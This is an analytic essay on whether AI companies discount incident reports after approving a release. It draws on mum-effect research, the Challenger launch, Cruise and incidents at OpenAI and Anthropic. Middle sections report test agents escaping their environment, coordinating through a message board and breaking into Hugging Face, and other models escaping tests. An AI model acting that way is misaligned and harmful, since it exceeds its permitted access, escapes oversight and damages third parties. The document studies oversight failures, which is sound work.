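| Commercial incentive without self-deception | High severity ratings followed by weak action, especially where a rollback would cost a lot |
| Fear of bringing bad news | Milder wording in each version on the way up; anonymous reports harsher than signed ones |
| Normalization of deviance | A limit for acceptable behavior that moves each time a problem does no visible harm |
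| Divided work | Accurate reports of the same problem in several teams' files, with no links between them |
| Discounting by those who approved | Lower ratings from them than from colleagues on matching reports, and only after approval |

Park, Im and Keil, in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, define the mum effect as a project member's reluctance to report bad news about a troubled project. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested a model of this reluctance in an experiment that varied how much damage the project's failure would do. Keil and other colleagues reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that they wrote biased reports about 60% of the time. The managers were more than twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse.

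If staff at an AI company soften their reports in this way, a senior manager could correctly weigh everything she reads and still be far too confident. Training her to recognize her own biases would not help. The same researchers call it the "deaf effect" when the people in charge ignore a warning that does reach them, which is closer to discounting.

#### The Challenger launch

Several of these explanations applied at once to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of problems with the O-rings. NASA had placed a constraint on launches in July 1985 because of those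 problems, and the manager of the booster project had waived it for six flights in a row. Officials at the two levels above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle project office at NASA's Marshall center, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to refer the matter upward. The most senior officials can't have discounted the engineers' advice, because they never received it.

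The managers who did hear the advice had some grounds for doubt. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, admitted he could not quantify the risk. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights with such damage had returned safely. Her explanation, which she called normalization of deviance, doesn't depend on anyone hiding the truth or breaking the rules. The Presidential Commission had already noticed that NASA and Thiokol, which hadn't expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, raised the amount of damage they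 considered acceptable as tests and flights revealed it. The first damage in flight appeared in November 1981 and proved to be the worst ever found on a primary O-ring in that type of joint, but nobody at Marshall assigned it a number in the problem-tracking system.

A shuttle's safe return was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose a serious fault would destroy the shuttle on one flight in ten, and without the fault every flight would return safely. Each safe flight then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9, so six safe flights only cut the odds roughly in half (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). An AI company would make the same mistake if it relaxed about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice because the first six people to receive it had ignored it.

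A reviewer may write "known issue, acceptable" because they discount reports after approving a release, or because they have grown used to the problem, which is called normalization of deviance. People who had no part in the approval can also grow used to a problem, so a comparison between approvers and colleagues on the same team may show no difference. A newcomer or an outsider is more likely to notice how far the standard has moved.

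#### Money, hiring and divided information

An executive may privately agree that a fault is serious and still keep the model available because withdrawing it would cost too much. Having someone else rate the reports would not change her decision, because she already agrees that the fault is serious.

The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could take risks that nearly all its employees would reject. For instance, it might hire people who already believe the risk is low, or divide the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk. The essay offers these as possibilities and does not try to show how much they matter. A commenter who works at OpenAI called selective hiring "very real" but doubted that the company separates information enough to explain why few staff worry about human extinction. They added that teams in any big company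 don't talk to each other unless someone works at it.

Selective hiring would mostly affect what reviewers believe before any report arrives. A team of optimists may put the initial risk at 1% where others would put it at 5%, and then weigh every report correctly. Its estimates will look low both before and after launch, whereas discounting caused by approval should appear only after approval.

### Tests on past records

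The most direct test is whether severity ratings fell after approval. Suppose the people who approved a model rated a certain kind of report 3.6 out of 5 on average before approval and 3.1 afterwards, while colleagues who took no part in the approval went from 3.5 to 3.3. A heavier workload or a new rating guide could account for the 0.2 drop that both groups share, which leaves 0.3 to explain among the approvers. The reports may also have changed, since professional testers tend to describe a problem more carefully than members of the public. Someone outside the team can check this by rating a sample of old and new reports with the dates and model names removed.

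The team may also have demanded stricter proof of bad news than of good news. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to show NASA that the rocket was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His engineers could not prove it, and he changed his recommendation. He did not realize until days later that the burden of proof had switched.

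The way an AI company reruns safety tests can be evidence that it holds bad results to a stricter standard than good ones. Suppose a faulty model fails a test 80% of the time. If the team accepts any pass but reruns a failure up to twice, the model's chance of passing rises from 20% to 49%. Engineers often have a sensible reason for a rerun, such as a suspected bug in the test, but bugs can also produce false passes. If the team almost never reran a pass, it was applying a double standard. The comparison should be between similar kinds of evidence, because one user's complaint needs more checking than an experiment on thousands of users.

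*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) provides some experimental evidence that people trust welcome news more. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change, giving numbers they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then read a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since participants thought both directions equally likely, they had no reason to favor either source. They still thought that messages favorable to their own political party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true.

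Thaler lists eight other experiments that tested whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Three found that they do, and five did not. So an investigator should not assume that a team has a double standard before looking at its records.

A third sign is that a reviewer's reasons for dismissing a report keep changing while her conclusion stays the same. She might first write that nobody could reproduce the problem. After a colleague reproduces it, the reviewer writes that it is rare, and when the logs show that it is common, she writes that the previous model did it too. Honest investigators also revise their reasons as they learn more. But if a reviewer's reasons often turn out to be wrong and her severity ratings never rise, the reasons probably don't determine the ratings.

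*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar test on four AI agents. Yang gave them the same artificial medical data and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. He described the exposure as alcohol in some runs and, in others, as a COVID-19 vaccine, which the agents had earlier rated as a much less likely cause. One method of analysis was wrong in both cases because it adjusted for medical visits and medication after the exposure, which hid a real harm in this data. One agent, GLM-5.2, preferred this method in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs.

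Yang then changed the data so that the same wrong method made a harmless exposure look harmful. With the changed data, GLM-5.2 never preferred the wrong method for the vaccine but did in 20% of the alcohol runs. An honest belief that vaccines need a different analysis would not explain why the preference reversed along with the result. In the original version, all four agents also did more work after finding the correct method if its answer conflicted with their expectations. However, another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, never preferred the wrong method, and Yang calls the evidence only suggestive of motivated reasoning. AI agents are not employees with a decision to defend, but the test also works on people. One can check whether a reviewer accepts an argument such as "the sample is too small" when it would count against good news. A company that uses AI agents to sort incident reports could also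 run the test on those agents directly.

Finally, a team may judge each report separately and never consider them together. Suppose staff must escalate a problem once they put the chance of a serious fault above 25%. Three reviewers each receive one report, raise their estimate from 5% to 17%, and close it. Together the three reports would have justified an estimate of 77%, but no one has discounted anything. An investigator can find such cases by grouping closed reports by type of harm and comparing each total with the number expected from a sound release. If reviewers saw the total and still started from 5% each time, discounting becomes a more likely explanation.

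Outsiders can rarely run all these tests, because they seldom see severity ratings or closed reports. In the public cases involving AI developers, they often have only the dates and the company's stated reasons.

### A study that would settle more

Past records can show that approvers rate reports lower than their colleagues do, but there are usually too many other differences to be sure why. A company could learn more by asking the same reviewers to rate matched reports on models they did and did not approve.

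The organizers would first collect real reports and ask people outside the company to pair those that describe the same kind of harm and have equally good evidence. In each pair, one report would concern a model the reviewer approved and the other a model that only her colleagues approved. Every report should go to some reviewers who approved the model and some who did not, so that small differences within a pair cancel out. Where possible, the organizers should hide whether the release is still in use, so that reviewers don't think about the consequences of a rollback.

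Each reviewer would rate severity from 1 to 5 and estimate how many of 100 sound releases, and how many of 100 seriously faulty ones, would lead to such a report in the first month. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives her likelihood ratio, which measures discounting more directly than her opinion of the model does.

The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose that it is looking for a gap of half a point, and that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of pairs is

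(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 ÷ 0.5)² = 31.4, or 32 after rounding up.

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An exact calculation for a sample this small adds about two pairs. The formula assumes the pairs are independent, which is reasonable if 32 reviewers rate one pair each. If eight reviewers rate four pairs each, the company will need more pairs, because one unusually defensive person would affect four results.

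As a check, reviewers should rate some other pairs of reports with the model's name removed. If the gap in ratings between approved and unapproved models is just as large for these pairs, the organizers probably matched the reports badly, or reviewers recognized the models from their style.

A larger study could also vary when reviewers learn which model they are judging. Little and Nunnari (2025) used this method in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* because the order in which a Bayesian receives information should not affect her final belief. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. When people knew their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%.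 In a companion experiment, participants only evaluated proposals, and learning first which party supported a proposal made no difference.

If this carries over to incident reports, a reviewer who must defend a release to customers or the press is more likely to discount them than one who only rates them. A company could test this by telling half the reviewers which model a report concerns before they read it and the other half afterwards. But it would need about 63 reviewers in each half to detect a half-point difference, which is probably more than most AI developers could find.

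The main weakness of the basic study is that nobody assigns approvals at random. Reviewers may approve the models they already like, and the same problem made Staw's experiment on failing investments hard to interpret. Merola notes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning must manipulate the motive. A company could do this by choosing at random which of two equally qualified reviewers takes part in the release decision. The chosen reviewer would still learn more about the model, and might rate a report lower because she had already allowed for the fault. Using faults discovered only after launch can reduce this problem.

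Reviewers will also know that they are in a study, and may guess its purpose and take more care than usual. Kahan warns that when experiments ask people for their opinion just before showing them contrary evidence, participants may deny that the evidence affected them so as not to look uninformed. Similarly, a reviewer who has just rated one report might choose a similar number for its pair to appear consistent, which would hide a real difference. Spacing the two reports a few weeks apart would help.

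A study with 32 pairs could also miss an effect that matters. Even if the average gap were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.36. That range includes 0.3, the shift that kept many serious reports from reaching senior staff in the earlier severity cutoff example. The company would need about 88 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size.

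## What the public record of AI developers shows

The evidence on the four cases below comes from company reports, a law firm's investigation, a congressman's letter and the press. None of it compares severity ratings made before a decision with ratings made after it, but it mostly shows who knew about a problem, when they knew and what they did next, which is enough to rule out some explanations.

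The developers had committed to something different in each case. Cruise had driverless cars on the road, and OpenAI had just released an update to ChatGPT. In 2026, OpenAI was working toward release dates, and Anthropic had published a reassuring assessment of its own risks.

### Cruise's driverless cars, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides at all hours. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath.

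The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. In those meetings, staff played a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found that leaders had focused on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

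Cruise's driverless cars kept running for another three weeks. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

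A lost report doesn't explain the company's response, because many people had the facts within a day. The company also didn't deny that the dragging had happened. It focused on who was at fault for the first collision, and it was right about that. But a company's cars can drive off with a person underneath even if the company didn't cause the crash.

Dissonance theory would predict that people who had put the cars on the road would prefer the easier question. They could also have preferred it because Cruise had permits and a reputation to lose. The silence in the meetings fits both explanations, since people leave out what they want to hide and also what they have come to think is irrelevant. The threat to the business is the simpler explanation, and nothing in the investigation's main findings requires a second one.

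### GPT-4o, April 2025

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, the results of the prepared tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that decision "the wrong call".

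How wrong the decision was at the time depends on how often testers say that an update feels off. Suppose they say it about a quarter of sound updates and three quarters of faulty ones. Their comment then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 5% chance of a serious fault to 14%. That would justify a few more days of testing but would not require cancelling the launch.

OpenAI's larger mistake was to weigh users' approval against testers' unease as if both were evidence about the same thing. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model was about as likely to do well with users as a sound one. The good result with users was therefore very weak evidence that the model wasn't flattering, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly testing the update with the same kind of measure used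 to train it.

All this happened before approval, so only OpenAI's actions after the launch can test the hypothesis. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began withdrawing the update.

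This case counts against the hypothesis. Festinger's theory predicts the most discounting after a contested decision, and OpenAI had approved this update against the judgment of its own expert testers. Even so, it began the rollback only four days after it began the rollout. It tried a patch first but didn't use the patch as a reason to keep the update.

Several things made the reversal easier than most. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the flattery, and Festinger thought that people have trouble resisting plain facts. The earlier version was ready to restore. OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised the model's improved personality on April 25, but within days he conceded that it was too sycophantic. The case is strong evidence against the idea that people defend an approved release whatever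 they hear about it. It is much weaker evidence about how they would treat an ambiguous report, such as a single worrying conversation, about a launch that executives have promoted for months.

The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in appearing quick, though users could check the main dates themselves. Outsiders still don't know whether the people who approved the update also decided to withdraw it. If someone else made the second decision, the case shows that the company could reverse course, but not that the approvers changed their minds.

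### OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not approved a release, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Staff might therefore have wanted to defend the decision to run the tests, rather than a decision to release.

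OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary on the same day in August. Together they record in unusual detail what staff noticed and did.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unclear; the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
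| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | The overloaded server had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness; tests resumed on July 7 |
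| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| July 19 | The security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first observation.

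The handling of the late-May observation looks like a failure to pass information on. The team that saw the activity knew something that the leaders needed but still did not have on July 5, almost six weeks later. Training continued in the meantime, and the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The delay may therefore have made the problem worse.

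The June decision comes closest to discounting in this case, because the people involved had the important facts. The responders had identified the test causing the alert and found that its agents were leaving one another messages and using the server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then let the test run.

There is a reasonable case for what they did. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to try to hack things, so alerts about scanning are likely whether or not anything has gone wrong, and many must be harmless. But agents that were meant to work alone would have little innocent reason to build a message board, so the board should have been treated as much stronger evidence of a problem than the scanning.

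OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's reasoning or disclosed whether they had any part in approving the test, how many other alerts they were handling or what instructions they had. June 27 was a Saturday, when most companies have fewer people at work. Any of these facts could change the conclusion. If the staff had no stake in the test, dissonance would not explain what they did, and the likelier explanations would be habit, haste or poor rules.

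OpenAI wrote that behavior like this does not always "fit neatly" within the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer who finds an agent on the wrong server will ask how it got there and fix the vulnerability, while someone who studies how models behave might ask why the agent was looking for a way out and expect it to find another.

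That difference seems to have mattered on July 5. Responders acted on the problem as they understood it and took the server offline the same day, but they treated it as a weakness to repair. Tests resumed two days later with the repair in place, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet by a different route. We can't tell from the repair alone whether the team was protecting its decision or believed the fix had worked.

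The responders who investigated on June 27 had identified the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, its existence "was not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. The finding had not reached those leaders, unless they had heard about it and forgotten. This gap in information therefore explains the July decision better than commitment does.

The alerts of June 27 and July 19 are roughly comparable. Both came from OpenAI's security monitoring, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test. In June the staff let it run, and in July they began stopping it five and a half hours after the alert, on a Sunday, before anyone had connected it with Hugging Face. If June had been typical of how staff protected their tests, the July response should have been slower. The comparison is limited because the July activity was more serious and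 the staff had already dealt with one compromised server by then.

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident differ in how much blame the company accepts. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits an error of judgment rather than only a missed opportunity. The difference is weak evidence, though, because different groups may have drafted the two documents.

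Part of the failure was that OpenAI did not run its existing automated monitors on these tests, which is a separate problem from how people judged reports. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI later found that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That warning would have helped only if the person who received it had taken it more seriously than the on-call staff took the June alert. OpenAI has since drawn up new rules on who must respond and who can stop a test.

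#### Release dates and the two employees

In September 2026, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

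A longer Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes every safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety practices faster and said it had slowed some AI development to do so. The two employees said the company had taken no extra precautions in response to their emails.

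On this account, the executives gave a deadline as their reason and didn't argue that the monitoring was good enough. A commercial incentive could explain that without self-deception. But only a short paraphrase of the emails is public, and the full reply may have included an argument about the monitoring. Nothing published connects the two employees with the team that noticed the message board in late May.

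Executives who promise a release date to staff, partners or investors may in effect approve the release weeks before the formal decision, which comes after testing. The Sun Journal carried a report of a similar case in 2024, when members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The company had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began.

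If reviewers were already committed to the release date before approval, their severity ratings would be low both before and after it, and a comparison would show no change. In such a company, the investigator should find out when managers set the date and compare ratings from before and after that.

OpenAI may also have paid too little attention to security in general, regardless of who had approved what. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A weakness that old can't have come from a decision about a test in 2026. General neglect should affect reports of every kind, while discounting should occur mainly among people with a decision to defend.

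凤凰网 describes two reports that outside researchers made to OpenAI. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI at first questioned the researchers' methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote disparagingly in a shared channel about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Their report sat in the official bug-reporting program until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They replied promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

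Stuckey was responsible for the systems that Hacktron had criticized, and he first responded by attacking the people who brought the news. Discrediting the messenger is one of the methods of reducing dissonance that Festinger listed. But an overworked man might do the same in a crisis, and one message is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind. Stuckey did not delay the second report once he had heard of it. The delay came from the queue, so teaching senior staff about bias would not have shortened it.

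Later in the year, OpenAI became more willing to change its plans. In late September it disclosed that its latest models had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

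The canceled launch shows that OpenAI did not always put its schedule first. But the Hugging Face intrusion had already made the company's safety practices a subject of worldwide debate, and another failure would have hurt the company more. The cancellation also came before release, so executives could accept the researchers' objections without admitting that the public had been using a faulty model.

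Whether fear kept people from speaking up is harder to assess. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, too late to have kept anyone quiet in May. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides of that dispute. The two employees who emailed the executives evidently felt able to complain, as did the staff who kept asking about monitoring for months, but their complaints did not change the outcome.

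### Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* that assessed, among other catastrophic risks, whether its models could help individuals or small groups obtain known types of chemical and biological weapons. It rated that risk "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed for its stronger models included classifiers, which are automatic filters that block dangerous answers, and manual vetting of any users exempt from them.

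At that time the classifiers had not been running for one large group of people for about nine months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of this in its next report, on August 14. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations held through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted help with a weapon.

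A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged conversations. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have received a report to discount. When staff wrote the February assessment, they had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where harm could occur. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed the assessment's section on automated research, so its review was not designed to find a gap in the biological filters.

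After Anthropic found the gap, it used one of its models to search every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information that could be used for both good and bad purposes.

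Reading all 62 was right. The random 30 are less reassuring because they came from a group of 378. Even if 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were others it did not know about. That inference is sensible, and people keen to protect an earlier verdict might well avoid it.

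#### Which ratings changed

Anthropic changed two ratings in August. It retroactively raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low because of the gap in the filters. It also raised its current rating for harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that neither rating rose above "low".

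Contrary to the hypothesis, people who had published a reassuring rating made it less reassuring after bad news. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review of the draft that Anthropic had Claude write.

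In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for this, noting that it did not have to disclose the new information, some of which he called rather alarming. He allowed that it might have left out the worst. Changing "very low" to "low" is also far easier for a company than a rollback. The filters were back on by April, so Anthropic could admit in August that the February rating was wrong without withdrawing anything. The correction is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can revise a published judgment, but it doesn't show what they would do if the revision meant taking a popular model away from customers.

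Anthropic's response to an outsider's tip in April 2026 is a better test of how it reacts under pressure. The company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. This route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the Mythos Preview access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Staff were slow to notice the problem, but their quick response once they knew is the opposite of what would be expected if they discounted incident reports.

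#### Incidents that nobody noticed for three months

Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) summarized what the company had told him in a letter to its chief executive. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

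The three incidents came from a review of 141,006 test runs. If each took place in a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 2% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Occasional spot checks were therefore unlikely to find the incidents, which were found after somebody decided to run a search designed for the purpose.

This means Anthropic was late to look for the evidence, not that it discounted evidence it already had. Festinger expected people to avoid information that might be unwelcome, which would explain why no one at Anthropic searched until another company's disclosure made the question hard to ignore. A shortage of time would explain it equally well. One could test between these explanations by checking whether Anthropic had searched the same transcripts more thoroughly for welcome findings, such as signs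 that its models were improving. If it had neglected the transcripts for every purpose, avoidance would be a poor explanation.

Someone may have noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. Casar had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the outside security firm Irregular did, and Anthropic had not answered. If someone did notice, the case would look much more like OpenAI's.

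At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It had also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with weaker safeguards to commit to a set of practices, because the incidents had happened in other companies' environments. These measures would shorten the time before someone notices an incident, but they don't address how staff would treat a report about a model they had already approved.

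On balance, the corrections reflect well on how Anthropic treats bad news that has reached it, but the delays reflect poorly on how it looked for such news. The company should get only partial credit for the corrections about the test incidents, since a competitor prompted them. It can get more credit for those about the filters, because it reported a failure that few outsiders could have discovered.

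### The cases side by side

| Case | Did the people deciding have the report? | Best explanation | Evidence of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, after the crash | Yes, within a day | Protecting permits and reputation | Some: leaders dwelt on who caused the first collision |
| GPT-4o, before launch | Yes | Misplaced trust in users' ratings | Does not apply, since approval came later |
| GPT-4o, after launch | Yes, within days | Staff took the users' reports seriously | Evidence against |
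| OpenAI, June 27 alert | Yes | Unclear; possibly habit, workload or poor rules | Possible, but the staff's reasons and role are unknown |
| OpenAI, July 5 incident | Only in part | Divided information | Little |
| OpenAI, the two employees' emails | Yes | Pressure to meet release dates | Possible, if the executives came to doubt the concern |
| Anthropic, missing filters | No | A setting also switched off the logging | None; the company later raised the rating |
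| Anthropic, test incidents | Apparently not | Nobody searched the transcripts | None, unless someone noticed earlier |

The "best explanation" column gives our judgment based on incomplete records. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For example, an executive under pressure to meet a deadline may knowingly accept a risk at first, then gradually persuade herself that it is small.

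The public hears mostly about failures, so the table doesn't show how often AI developers discount reports. Suppose a company receives 100 serious reports, discounts 10 and handles the other 90 well. If half of the discounted reports lead to harm that becomes public, and the press covers 2% of the 90 handled well, the public will hear of about seven reports. Nearly three quarters of those will be discounted ones, compared with 10% of all the reports.

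The public record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it omits cases in which a team dismissed a report and nobody traced the harm back to the model. These may be the best examples of discounting, since ambiguous reports of scattered harm are the easiest to explain away and the hardest for journalists to find. Cases such as a break-in at another company become public partly because the victim investigates.

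Comparisons between companies are unreliable because they depend on what each company discloses. The public knows about Anthropic's missing filters because Anthropic published the numbers, and The Next Web noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that never checked its contractor platforms, or checked them and didn't publish the results, would have a cleaner public record.

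Hindsight also distorts the individual cases. Readers know what the agents did in July, which the on-call staff did not know when they handled the alert of June 27. The staff may have let dozens of similar tests run that month and been right every time but one, or they may have dismissed every alert they received. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many alerts its hacking tests set off that spring and summer, how many led staff to stop a test, and how many of the others turned out to matter.

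## Before launch: writing down what would reverse the decision

Before a launch, a team can write down reversal criteria, which are conditions that would trigger a pause, a rollback or a new decision. A criterion might be a certain number of serious reports in one week, or a single confirmed case of very grave harm. People can probably judge more fairly how much bad news is too much before they have a release to defend. Experiments on managers suggest that such rules can help, but their effect depends on who writes them and what happens when results reach the limit.

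### What made managers drop a failing product

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives considered launching a product and later received bad news about it. Most chose to continue with the product. The researchers tested five remedies. Giving the executives better information did little, as did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch. Having them commit in advance to a ready-made rule worked much better, and giving a new person the decision whether to continue worked slightly better still. None of the five eliminated the bias toward continuing.

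According to *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), between 45% and 100% of the managers in the earlier study kept the product, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information dropped it. Some managers had written a stopping rule and then ignored it.

The 2006 study examined why people persist. Its 142 participants, mostly MBA students, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. In the scenario, some made the launch decision themselves, knowing they would probably be promoted if the valve succeeded, and then managed the product. Others gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and spent the next two years on a different project. Everybody then learned that the valve had a much lower market share than expected because of a production problem that nobody could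 fix. Although the company could expect to make more money by selling the equipment than by continuing, 68 of the 130 people who had favored the launch (52%) chose to continue.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was early optimism, whether or not people had made the launch decision. Participants who had a higher opinion of the valve beforehand judged the same disappointing market share more favorably. An analyst had told participants that market share would account for 70% of the valve's success, and the new figures didn't change that. But when a factor turned out worse than participants expected, they also tended to decide that it was less important.

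The study doesn't rule out commitment as a cause. The effect of having made the launch decision was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for participants' beliefs (p = 0.12), but people who had made the decision still had a little over twice the odds of continuing, almost the same as before the adjustment. The adjusted 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 6 times the odds, so commitment may have had no effect or a large one.

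The shift in what people considered important is a good reason for AI developers to write down their priorities before launch. Suppose a team agrees before launch that false medical advice is the worst thing its chatbot could produce. After a month of complaints about medical advice, the team may feel that users mainly care about speed. If the launch record ranks the harms, anyone who reads it can see that the team's priorities have changed.

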